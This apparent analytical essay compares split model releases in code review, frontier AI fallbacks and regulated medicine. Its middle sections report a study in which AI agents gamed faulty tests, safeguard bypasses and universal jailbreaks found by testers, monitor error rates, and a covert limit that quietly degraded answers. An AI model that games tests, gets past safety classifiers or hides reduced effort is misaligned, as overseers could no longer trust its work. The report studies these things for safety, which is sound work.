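A split could free engineers' attention or swamp it, depending on how many routine changes the candidate escalates. Suppose the incumbent escalates 4% of routine changes and 40% of critical ones, so that engineers receive 3,800 routine and 2,000 critical changes a month. After the split, routine submissions grow by 30%:

| Candidate's escalation rate | Routine changes for engineers | Total workload |
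|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4,940 | up 20% |
| 3.1% | about 3,800 | unchanged |
| 2% | 2,470 | down 23% |

A 20% increase in review work can cause long delays if the reviewers are already busy. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from a change's arrival to its completion is the review time divided by 1 − *u*, where *u* is the share of time the reviewers are busy. If the extra work raises *u* from 80% to 96%, changes take five times as long on average.

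Engineers may respond by reviewing more quickly, which can harm the critical segment. Each month the incumbent escalates 95 seriously defective critical changes to them. If hurried engineers wrongly approve an extra 5% of these, nearly five more defects get through, and the split loses most of its benefit even though the incumbent's miss rate hasn't changed. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of interference may affect their results for RADAR. As RADAR takes over low-risk changes at Meta, the queue for the rest may change, which may account for part of the improvement they measured.

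The company can watch for this by tracking how long critical changes wait for an engineer and how many of them engineers approve without comment. A more direct measure is the share of planted defects that engineers catch, which should stay the same after the split. If it falls, the company can reserve some reviewers for critical changes and limit how many routine changes one author or agent may have open. It should not tell the candidate to escalate less, because that could raise the miss rate on routine changes.

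### Authors who adapt to the faster route

With server-side labels, an author can't pass off a payments change as documentation, but can still change the work itself. An engineer might move a discount calculation from the payments folder to a shared one, where later edits take 6 minutes to review instead of 10. The move may even be good design. Another engineer might split a large change into small, harmless-looking ones. The labels would be correct under the company's rules, but the routine segment would no longer match the kinds of change the candidate was tested on.

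The evidence on how authors respond is mixed. Xu and colleagues found that human submissions became significantly smaller after projects adopted the AI reviewer. People may have been splitting their work, or they may simply have attempted less. Xu and colleagues also cite research on academic peer review in which superficial rewriting with AI was enough to manipulate AI reviewers' scores. A study by He and colleagues looked at a company that set a target for the number of merged changes per engineer. This gave engineers an incentive to split up their work, yet the added changes were larger and more often features or bug fixes. Neither study involved a faster route for selected types of change, so neither can show how strongly authors would respond to one.

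Even a moderate response from authors could matter. Suppose edits to shared code account for 5% of defective routine changes when the company runs its test. The candidate misses 12% of these defects and 3.6% of the others, for an average of about 4%, while the incumbent misses 4% of both. If authors move enough work that edits to shared code reach 30% of defective routine changes, the candidate's average rises to 6.1%. That is 2.1 points worse than the incumbent, so the candidate now exceeds the 2-point margin in the segment it passed, even though the model is unchanged.

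This drift is slow, so the company should look for it over months rather than days. A 4% fall in critical changes would be lost in normal daily variation, but it would show up in the monthly total, which would fall from 5,000 to 4,800. If changes arrive independently, that total normally stays within about 140 of its average. The company should also compare the mix of change types and sizes each month with the mix in its test set.

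If the mix has shifted, the company can recalculate the candidate's miss rate, weighting each type by its current share, and test more cases of any type that has grown. The server can discourage authors from splitting up their changes by classifying all changes for the same task as one unit. Faster review of critical changes would also give authors less reason to avoid that review.

### AI agents that work in both segments

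The same AI agent may write documentation and then payments code. If the candidate approves a shortcut in the routine work, the agent could take that as permission to do the same elsewhere. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, with 20,111 agents, on how such behaviour spreads. *Reward hacking* means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

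Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. Agents were told not to bypass tests or write special cases for them, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, usually by returning the expected wrong answer for that input. In most team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' code, in which code that had passed the visible tests was labelled "accepted".

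These are the main results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used for about four fifths of the agents. They come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Record contains only honest work | 4% |
| Record contains an accepted cheat | 94% |
| Record adds that an audit reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| An AI reviewer has judged the cheat, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
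| New problem in the same conversation, after seeing an accepted cheat | 70% |
| New problem in the same conversation, after an empty record | 32% |

The last two rows matter most for a split release because the record for the new problem was empty, and the agents had carried the behaviour over from earlier work. The effect largely disappeared (39% compared with 32%) when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

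Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

The results support the concern that an agent that sees an accepted shortcut in routine work may take a similar one in critical work later in the same conversation. They are much weaker evidence of a lasting change, given what happened with fresh agents and in the networks. The second problem was also a programming exercise with a faulty test, so the study doesn't show that a shortcut in documentation leads to one in payments code. Most real tasks can be completed honestly, which removes much of the reason to cheat. The risk also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported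 the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

The candidate makes this problem worse only if it approves more shortcuts than the incumbent would. The company can test that by giving both models routine changes that contain hard-coded test answers. It can then give agents a critical task with a faulty test, some right after routine work and others in a new session. Detecting a difference between 70% and 32% would require about 25 agents per group, but detecting one between 39% and 32% would require more than 700 per group.

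The simplest remedy is to start a new session, with a separate memory, whenever an agent moves to critical work. Vaid suggests labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Warnings from honest agents are most useful early, before a cheat is marked as accepted. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one already marked as accepted. Rejected code should probably be hidden from agents too, since a third of them cheated after seeing some, although Vaid did not test hiding it.

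### Comparing whole teams instead of single changes

A new model's effect is usually measured by randomly assigning individual changes to the old or new model and comparing the results. This can miss all of the effects described above. If the new model's approvals lengthen the queue for engineers, changes in both groups wait longer, and the comparison shows no difference. The same problem applies to effects that spread through the libraries and AI agents both groups share. Authors also have no reason to reshape their work when the reviewing model is chosen at random. In a split release, every critical change goes to the old model, so there is no second group of critical changes to compare.

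The company can create a control group by assigning whole teams or code repositories at random. Half use the split, while the other half keep the old model for everything. The company then compares only the critical changes. Because the old model reviews these changes in both groups, a difference too large to be chance would mean that the split is affecting critical work indirectly.

The drawback is a much smaller effective sample, because changes within a team resemble each other. If *m* is the number of changes per team and ρ is their similarity on a scale from 0 to 1, the sample shrinks by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With 40 teams, 125 critical changes each and a ρ of 0.05, the 5,000 critical changes in a month provide about as much information as 700 independent ones. Missed defects, at about five a month, are far too rare for this comparison. Waiting times and the share of planted defects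 that engineers catch would show an effect sooner.

Existing field studies compare larger units but don't assign them randomly. Xu and colleagues compared repositories whose maintainers chose whether to adopt the AI reviewer, and He and colleagues compared developers who chose when to start using AI tools. A company that plans to introduce a split gradually can improve on these studies with little extra effort by randomly choosing which teams go first.

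The comparison also works only if the teams are separate enough. If two teams share reviewers or a library, a problem caused by one will affect the other, so the company should assign them to the same group. Grouping can't isolate a library that every team uses. A fault there would reach both groups at once, as CrowdStrike's file reached all of its customers, so the company has to review such code as critical and release it in stages.

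## Frontier models released with some subjects held back

Developers of *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, sometimes keep a new model away from a subject because the model is too good at it, whereas the code-review company keeps its new model away from critical changes because the model reviews them badly. A model that can find software flaws and write code to exploit them is useful to criminals as well as to the engineers who fix the flaws. The developer can let the new model answer most requests and have an older, weaker model answer those on dangerous subjects. Passing a flagged request to another model is called a *fallback*.

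As in code review, a classifier separates the released segment from the held-back one. But requests in ordinary language have no file paths, so the developer has to sort them by content. An engineer who mislabels a payments change is probably in a hurry, but some users will work hard to get past this classifier, and someone planning a cyberattack may try thousands of wordings.

### One model released as two products

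On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model as two products with the same *weights*, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers that check for dangerous subjects. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards and limited access to vetted partners that defend important software. Two months earlier, it had restricted a similar model, Claude Mythos Preview, to such partners because of the model's hacking ability.

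When a classifier flagged a request in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead of Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. However, Anthropic gave each model 250 attempts to turn known Firefox crashes into working exploits. Without safeguards, the new model succeeded 88.4% of the time, and Opus 4.8 still succeeded 8.8% of the time.

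The classifiers covered four subjects:

| Subject | Anthropic's concern | What the classifiers flagged at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Easier and cheaper attacks | Offensive work, including work that defenders also do |
| Biology and chemistry | Help with developing weapons | Most requests |
| Distillation | Rivals training their own models on Fable 5's answers | Requests that looked like part of such an attempt |
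| Frontier AI development | Speeding up developers with weaker safeguards | A narrow set of tasks, such as building systems to train large models |

The cybersecurity check has two stages. A *probe*, which reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, so this slower check runs on only a small part of the traffic. The two results together determine whether to block the conversation.

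A code-review router chooses a model before the review starts, but Fable 5's classifiers keep checking during the work. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic says the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on its cyber evaluations, so the early turns were presumably preparation. Continuous checking can catch a task that only starts to look dangerous partway through, but it may also change the model in the middle of a legitimate task.

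In Anthropic's apps, the fallback was automatic and the user saw a notice. The API, which developers use to call the model from their own programs, refused flagged requests by default and gave a reason. Developers could write their own fallback or ask Anthropic to apply one.

Fallbacks occurred in under 5% of sessions at launch, but some users could still have lost almost all access. If 3% of sessions were about biology and every one of them fell back, the overall rate could still be under 5%. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, the testing company Vals AI got refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

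### The safety margin

Any classifier will block some harmless requests and miss some dangerous ones. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to allow only requests that looked very clearly safe. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the probably harmless requests that a classifier blocks the *safety margin*, and says that Fable 5's margin for cybersecurity was much larger than in any earlier launch.

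Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 of every million requests seek dangerous help. A narrow classifier might flag 90 of them along with 1,000 harmless requests, while a broad one might flag 99 along with 20,000 harmless requests. The broad classifier catches nine more dangerous requests but raises 19,000 more false alarms. That would be hard to accept if every false alarm meant a refusal, but with a fallback the user still gets an answer from the next-best model.

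Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends the broad block as a way to release the model sooner. Waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed Fable 5 by "weeks or months". During that delay, Opus 4.8 would have been the best Claude model available to the public, so biologists whose questions went to it lost little from the earlier release. Users in other fields got the new model earlier.

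The dates allow a rough check of this argument. Anthropic announced a narrower biology block on August 7, 59 days after the launch. Fable 5 was offline for 19 of those days, so users in other fields gained about 40 days of access.

The argument also depends on the block withstanding people trying to get past it, and the evidence at launch was mixed. Anthropic cited more than 1,000 hours of outside testing that found no *universal jailbreak*, a single method that unlocks a whole class of dangerous tasks. But according to the system card, about 1,000 hours came from a public contest to attack Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards. Fable 5 itself faced about 2,000 attempts in a private contest, and none succeeded. Even if those attempts were independent, the rule of three would allow a success rate of up to 1 in 670, and determined attackers can make far more than 2,000 attempts.

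The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found a jailbreak that worked on single questions within a few hours. After about two more days, it got some multi-step tasks past the safeguards, though it could not reliably complete long ones.

### Limits that users could not see

Anthropic at first used a hidden limit for frontier AI development. When a classifier detected such work, Fable 5 still answered but made its answer less effective, without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed the limit in the system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

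*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes the protests that began within hours of the launch. Critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, objected to Anthropic secretly cutting off access to a research tool. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic would still use its best model for the research it was restricting for others, which would increase its power without stopping the advance of AI.

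Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the launch. Requests about frontier AI development would now fall back to Opus 4.8, with a notice. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time to achieve. According to the company, a hidden safeguard can be narrower and cause very few false alarms, which allowed Anthropic to release the model sooner.

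That is an advantage, but a hidden limit makes every answer on the subject suspect. A researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the question was too hard or the limit was active, so they don't know when to try another model. Making the limit visible fixed that problem, although Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

### How one disputed boundary took both models offline

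On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. The order took effect immediately and required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

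Anthropic argues that the bypass exposed nothing the split was meant to withhold. In its tests, less capable models, including Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit one of them, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same. If this is right, the fallback model could have given much the same help had the classifier caught the requests. This is the company's own account, though it says Amazon and the government took part in the review.

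The dispute suggests that a wide safety margin has a side effect. When a classifier blocks more harmless requests, there are more ways to get past it without reaching anything dangerous. Each still counts as a bypass, and outsiders may find it hard to tell trivial ones from serious ones. Anthropic has since begun drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it goes beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score very low on the first criterion.

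The suspension lasted 19 days and affected every subject, even though more than 95% of sessions had involved no fallback. One reason was that the order distinguished between users by nationality, which the classifiers could not do. The design of the release also left no obvious smaller remedy. The question was whether Anthropic's existing block on offensive cybersecurity work in Fable 5 was good enough, and restricting more subjects would have relied on the same kind of classifier. Vetted partners also lost Mythos 5, although their version had never relied on the cybersecurity block. Customers could go back to Opus 4.8, which the order did not cover, just as the code-review company could switch all its changes back to the old model.

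The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some US organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 came back on July 1 with a stricter classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 is therefore somewhat less useful than before for ordinary programming, which Anthropic never meant to restrict.

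### Narrowing the biology block

Anthropic later loosened the biology block. It rewrote the rules that define which biology requests are dangerous, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could answer many more everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, by then Opus 5.

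The drop suggests that much of the original block was safety margin. If the new classifier catches every dangerous request that the old one caught, at least 85 of every 100 earlier biology fallbacks were false alarms. Anthropic checked that the new version "would still generally trigger" on harmful research and on dual-use research, which could be used for good or harm. But it published no miss rate for either version. A non-inferiority test would need both rates to show how many more dangerous requests the new classifier might let through.

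### Working out which model answered

Fallbacks also made Fable 5 hard to evaluate. Claude Code recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry and not in the answer itself, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had produced an answer. They also had to decide whether to count Opus 4.8's answers toward Fable 5's score.

*Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes several approaches. Artificial Analysis counted the fallback answers, which made up about 8% of the tasks in its main index, and ranked Fable 5 first. Vals AI published one set of scores that included the fallback answers and another that counted refusals as failures:

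| Vals AI test | Fallback answers included | Refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18%, second place | 55.56%, 94th place |

The difference between the two GPQA Diamond scores means that Opus 4.8 correctly answered about 38% of the questions under Fable 5's name. The higher score is closer to what someone using Anthropic's app would get, and the lower one is what a program with no fallback would get, but neither measures the underlying model's ability.

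In Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the safeguards intervened in about 35% of tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, close to the 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Where Opus 4.8 took over, the pass rate was 17.6%. Switching models may not explain the whole drop, because the tasks that triggered a switch could have been harder for any model.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, didn't run its verified evaluations. Anthropic required all prompts and answers to be stored for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests, and the foundation wouldn't expose its private test questions. Scores can also go out of date even if the model's weights don't change, because Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time, as it did in July and August.

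### A regression that a split would not have fixed

Fable 5 also had a problem closer to the one in code review, where the new model does worse. Anthropic simulated long conversations about suicide and self-harm and measured how often each model responded appropriately throughout:

| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai app |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 58% (±14) | 96% (±6) |
| Opus 4.8 | 61% (±10) | 85% (±7) |
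| Mythos Preview | 70% (±13) | not available |

Anthropic describes the API result as a regression from Mythos Preview. The margins of error are too wide to establish that from the scores alone, but experts who read the conversations also judged the new model slightly weaker overall than both older ones. For example, it more often suggested substitute behaviours for self-harm, a clinically contested approach, and more often introduced a diagnosis the user hadn't mentioned.

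Anthropic responded mainly by changing the *system prompt*, the standing instructions its app gives the model. With the new prompt, Fable 5 scored higher in the app than Opus 4.8. Some of that lead may come from the prompt rather than the model, but the scores are not evidence that a fallback to Opus 4.8 would have done better. In the API, the two models were only 3 points apart, so a fallback would have made little difference. In the code-review example, by contrast, the old model misses fewer than half as many critical defects as the new one.

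The prompt had less effect on answers that endorsed self-harm as a way of coping, and Anthropic says fixing those answers may require changes in training. The prompt also covers only Anthropic's own app, and developers who use the API have to add similar instructions themselves. People in distress may therefore get worse answers from another company's product that uses the same model.

### OpenAI's fallback for GPT-5.3-Codex

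OpenAI had released a model with a cybersecurity fallback four months before Fable 5. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first that the company treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity under its safety rules. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests, which OpenAI considered necessary but not sufficient for the rating. OpenAI could not rule out High capability, so, as in a non-inferiority test, it treated the uncertainty as a reason for caution and applied the safeguards.

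OpenAI's monitor, like Anthropic's, had two stages. A fast classifier picked out content about cybersecurity, with its threshold set to catch at least 90% of it. A slower reasoning model then judged how dangerous the content was. On a deliberately difficult test set, the second stage performed as follows:

| What the monitor judged | Dangerous items caught | Flagged items that were dangerous |
|---|---|---|
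| User prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Model answers | 88.8% | 24.1% |

About five of every eight flagged prompts were false alarms, and the monitor missed more than a fifth of the dangerous prompts. Ordinary traffic contains easier cases, which should reduce both kinds of error. It also contains far fewer dangerous prompts, which tends to increase the share of alarms that are false.

Testers found six universal jailbreaks of the monitor in 1,375 hours. OpenAI planned to fix them but decided they did not have to delay the release, because the monitor was only one layer of protection. The tasks and rules differed from those in Anthropic's contests, so the results don't show which company's safeguards were stronger.

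Anthropic drew the boundary by sorting individual requests, while OpenAI relied more on each account's record. Logged-in users could use GPT-5.3-Codex's advanced cyber capabilities by default, but those who often used them for high-risk work had to verify their identity through a program called Trusted Access for Cyber to keep them. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that monitors sent high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2, and that affected accounts could get GPT-5.3-Codex back by joining the program.

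OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The code's owner and an attacker could both send this request in identical words. A classifier that reads only the request can't distinguish between them, but an identity check provides some evidence. Because passing the check doesn't prove good intentions, OpenAI continued to monitor verified users.

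When access is sorted by account, an attacker with a new account keeps the default access until the monitors detect something suspicious. An honest developer whose account triggers the checks may lose the better model even for unrelated work. OpenAI planned to replace account-level checks with request-level ones in most cases.

Some users didn't know that a weaker model was answering. *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, reports that on February 12, a week after the launch, a user noticed that responses had become slower and felt different. The logs showed that GPT-5.2 was answering, and according to the post, this happened again even after identity verification. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the company said it planned to add notices to all versions of its coding tool. The notices seem to have been missing because the feature was unfinished, not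 because of a policy like Anthropic's hidden limit, but the effect on users was similar. OpenAI later retired both models from the tool for ChatGPT subscribers, according to another forum thread, *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions*.

### How the current models work

By December 2026, Anthropic used fallbacks in several models, including some that serve as fallbacks themselves. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describe these rules:

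| Model the user chose | Offensive cybersecurity | Dual-use biology | Frontier AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | no fallback | no fallback |

All these models block attempts to extract their internal reasoning, without falling back to another model. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a web page can trigger a fallback that the user did nothing to cause. In the apps, the conversation stays with the fallback model until the user switches back, and the original request may then trigger another fallback if it is still in the conversation. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. In the API, developers still have to set up the fallback themselves.

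Offensive cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8, although newer Opus models exist. A fallback model for a dangerous subject has to be weak in that subject, and newer models tend to be stronger. Opus 4.8 may therefore be harder for Anthropic to replace than the old model is for the code-review company, which can use any model that reviews critical changes well.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are again the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams and life scientists can apply for the Mythos version through separate verification programs. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to the safeguards. The loss in performance is much larger in the held-back subjects, and Anthropic doesn't recommend the Fable models for professional biology research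 or drug development.

OpenAI also combines limits on subjects with checks on users. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach "Critical", the level above "High", in cybersecurity. At launch it would review and patch code but not create exploits. Before the release, OpenAI said a group of testers would get the advanced cyber capabilities first, followed by users approved for the Daybreak Blue program.

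OpenAI's specialist security models in the API, GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, don't fall back to an older model. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access, and requests then return an error. If a customer gives each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI may block only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without those identifiers, one user's activity could cause the whole organization to lose access.

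## Restricted approvals in medicine and vehicle software

AI developers mostly set the limits on their own models and can change them at any time. Makers of drugs, medical devices and cars have less freedom because a regulator usually has to approve the product before it goes on sale, and often any important changes later. These regulators have long had to decide when to allow a product for some cases but not others.

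### A heart drug that harms some patients

Prasugrel stops blood platelets from clumping. Doctors give it with aspirin to people with a heart attack or severe angina who need a narrowed artery widened, usually with a stent. It acts faster and more strongly than the older drug clopidogrel, so it should prevent more clots but cause more bleeding.

*Prasugrel versus Clopidogrel in Patients with Acute Coronary Syndromes* (Wiviott, Braunwald and colleagues, 2007) reports the TRITON-TIMI 38 trial, which randomly assigned 13,608 patients in 30 countries to prasugrel or clopidogrel. Patients took their assigned drug for a median of 14.5 months. The companies behind prasugrel paid for the trial, but an independent committee judged every heart attack, stroke and major bleed without knowing which drug the patient had taken.

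| Outcome within 15 months | Clopidogrel | Prasugrel |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke | 12.1% | 9.9% |
| Major bleeding not related to bypass surgery | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| Fatal bleeding | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Death from any cause, heart attack, stroke or major bleeding | 13.9% | 12.2% |

For every 1,000 patients treated, prasugrel prevented 23 heart attacks and caused six extra major bleeds. The last row is a combined score. A strict guardrail on bleeding alone could have ruled out prasugrel for every patient.

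Because prasugrel had both benefits and harms, the investigators looked for groups of patients who did not benefit on the combined score, and found three. In the table, a *hazard ratio* compares the rate of bad outcomes on the two drugs, and a value above 1 means that patients did worse on prasugrel. The last column comes from Accord Healthcare's *PRASUGREL tablets, for oral use* (2024), the US label for a generic version.

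| Patients | Hazard ratio (95% interval) | Rule on the label |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier stroke or transient ischaemic attack (TIA) | 1.54 (1.02 to 2.32) | Do not use |
| Aged 75 or over | 0.99 (0.81 to 1.21) | Generally not recommended, with exceptions |
| Under 60 kg | 1.03 (0.69 to 1.53) | A risk factor for bleeding |

Of the trial's patients, 518, just under 4%, had a history of stroke or TIA. Among the 262 of them assigned to prasugrel, 57 died or had a heart attack, stroke or major bleed, about 17 more than expected at the clopidogrel rate. Among the other 13,090 patients, prasugrel prevented about 129 such outcomes. Overall, it therefore prevented about 111, and would have prevented about 129 if all the patients with an earlier stroke or TIA had taken clopidogrel.

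### What made the exclusion credible

The investigators found this group after seeing the results, which is how many false subgroup findings arise. An interaction test gave a probability of 0.006 that chance alone would produce a difference this large between patients with and without a history of stroke or TIA. But the paper reports results for at least ten patient characteristics, and a Bonferroni correction for ten comparisons would lower the significance threshold to 0.005, so the statistics alone would not have settled whether the difference was real.

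The finding was more believable because earlier research on stroke patients had linked taking two antiplatelet drugs, rather than one, to more bleeding inside the skull. A stronger drug could be expected to increase that risk. The results of TRITON-TIMI 38 fitted this explanation, since prasugrel was associated with more bleeding inside the skull than clopidogrel only among patients with an earlier stroke or TIA. In that group, six patients on prasugrel and none on clopidogrel had such bleeding. Among everyone else, 13 patients on prasugrel and 17 on clopidogrel did.

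A plausible mechanism can mislead, as it did with glyceryl trinitrate for stroke. Unlike that treatment, prasugrel had already succeeded overall, so the subgroup finding only narrowed who should get it. If the finding was wrong, about 4% of patients would get the standard drug instead of a somewhat better one. If it was right and doctors ignored it, some of those patients would bleed into the brain. The case for treating everyone else came from the other 96% of the trial, rather than from a small subgroup. The American College of Cardiology's *TRITONTIMI 38* (2014), a summary of the trial for doctors, similarly concludes that patients at higher risk of bleeding who gain no extra benefit should probably not take the drug.

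The boundary is also practical because it needs no risk score or threshold. A doctor can ask about an earlier stroke before giving the first dose, and the treatment can't change the answer. Some patients who should be excluded will probably still get the drug, because a patient in the middle of a heart attack may forget a brief TIA or never have had it diagnosed. The label's boxed warning, the most prominent kind, rules out prasugrel for anyone with a history of stroke or TIA.

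### What the label leaves to the doctor

For patients aged 75 or over, the label generally advises against prasugrel, but says doctors may consider it for those with diabetes or an earlier heart attack, in whom its effect appears to be greater. For patients under 60 kg, it warns of bleeding without telling doctors to avoid the drug. The label's wording roughly follows the trial results, which showed net harm in patients with an earlier stroke or TIA, but neither net harm nor net benefit in older or lighter patients.

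Another restriction is that doctors should not start prasugrel in patients who are likely to need urgent bypass surgery. Among the few trial patients who had bypass surgery, 13.4% of those who took prasugrel had major bleeding related to the operation, compared with 3.2% of those who took clopidogrel. The danger is clearer than for light patients, but doctors can't always predict who will need surgery. The label's advice to stop the drug at least seven days before any operation, when possible, partly makes up for this.

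None of these rules physically prevents a doctor from prescribing the drug. In the United States, doctors may legally prescribe an approved drug in ways its label advises against, so the exclusion works only if they check whether it applies to the patient and follow it.

### Planning changes to medical AI in advance

The drug prasugrel has not changed since the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 2009, but a medical device that contains AI may get a new model every few months. The device's maker normally has to send the FDA a new application, called a *marketing submission*, before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

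A maker can avoid some of these applications with a *predetermined change control plan*, which the FDA reviews together with the device. The maker can then make the planned changes without applying again. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), says a plan should describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely effects. The December 2024 version it replaced explains each part in detail and gives hypothetical examples.

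That version recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. The maker might retrain the model on new data to make it more accurate, add support for another camera, or improve the device for a particular group of patients. The changes must stay within the device's intended use. StarFish Medical, a device consultancy, warns that under the current guidance the FDA is unlikely to authorize changes described only in general terms.

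The maker also has to specify the *acceptance criteria*, the results a new version must achieve before release. For example, the maker of software that warns hospital staff when a patient's condition becomes unstable may want fewer false alarms. The new version has to achieve that while keeping its sensitivity (the share of unstable patients it detects) within a non-inferiority margin of the original device's. An even closer parallel to the code-review company's problem is an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its maker may speed it up only if its sensitivity and its specificity (the share of healthy cases it leaves alone) stay above set levels.

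The 2024 version asks makers to compare each new model with both the original device and its latest version, to catch gradual drift. It also asks them to state which high-risk patient groups they will test separately and how they will avoid overfitting to test data they reuse.

In the plan, the maker must also state whether each update will be *global*, going to every device, or *local*, differing between hospitals or patients, and must describe the conditions that call for a local update. In the FDA's example, a maker uses new data on patients with a particular disorder to retrain software that recommends ventilator settings. The plan described this change in advance, so the maker can install it only at the hospitals where it applies.

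### When an update fails its criteria

The plan should state that if an update fails its tests and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker will record the failure and not release the update. The maker may test again if it finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. A damaged set of test images might qualify, but a model that misses too many tumours would not.

Suppose the faster imaging system passes for adults but misses too many cancers in children, and the plan covered one global update with criteria for all patients. The maker might want to release the update for adults and keep the old version for children. None of the FDA's examples covers this case, but the rules suggest that the maker would need a new submission. An update fits a plan only if the plan describes it and the maker follows the planned methods and criteria. This plan described a release for all patients,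 and the update did not meet the criteria for that release. Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm, also reads the current guidance as requiring a new submission for a change that isn't in the plan or can't meet the plan's acceptance criteria.

The FDA applies this even when an update improves results for a subgroup. In another of its examples, a maker retrains an ultrasound aid already authorized for adults and children. The new model does better in some of the children, and the maker wants to say so on the label. Because the plan didn't include that change, the maker has to apply again. The ventilator maker would also have to apply again if it judged correct answers by a different standard from the one in its plan, even though the plan named the right patients.

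The maker can't solve the problem by rewriting the plan after the failure, because the FDA expects most changes to an authorized plan to need a new submission. But it could have proposed separate criteria for adults and children from the start, with a rule that only the groups that passed would get the update. A plan could probably include this split if the FDA authorized it and the device could reliably identify children.

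The guidance is not legally binding, and it says that significant departures "likely" require a new submission, so the answer could differ for a particular device. Keeping the old version for everyone is always allowed. Releasing a version that departs from the plan is much riskier, because the device would generally count as "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law. Selling such a device is illegal, and the FDA can seek its seizure or a court order against the maker.

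### Software updates for cars

Carmakers face a related problem with software updates. In Europe, Japan and many other places, an authority approves a *vehicle type*, roughly a model, after checking its brakes, steering, lights and other systems against separate regulations. A later update could change a system so much that the results of those checks no longer apply to the car on the road.

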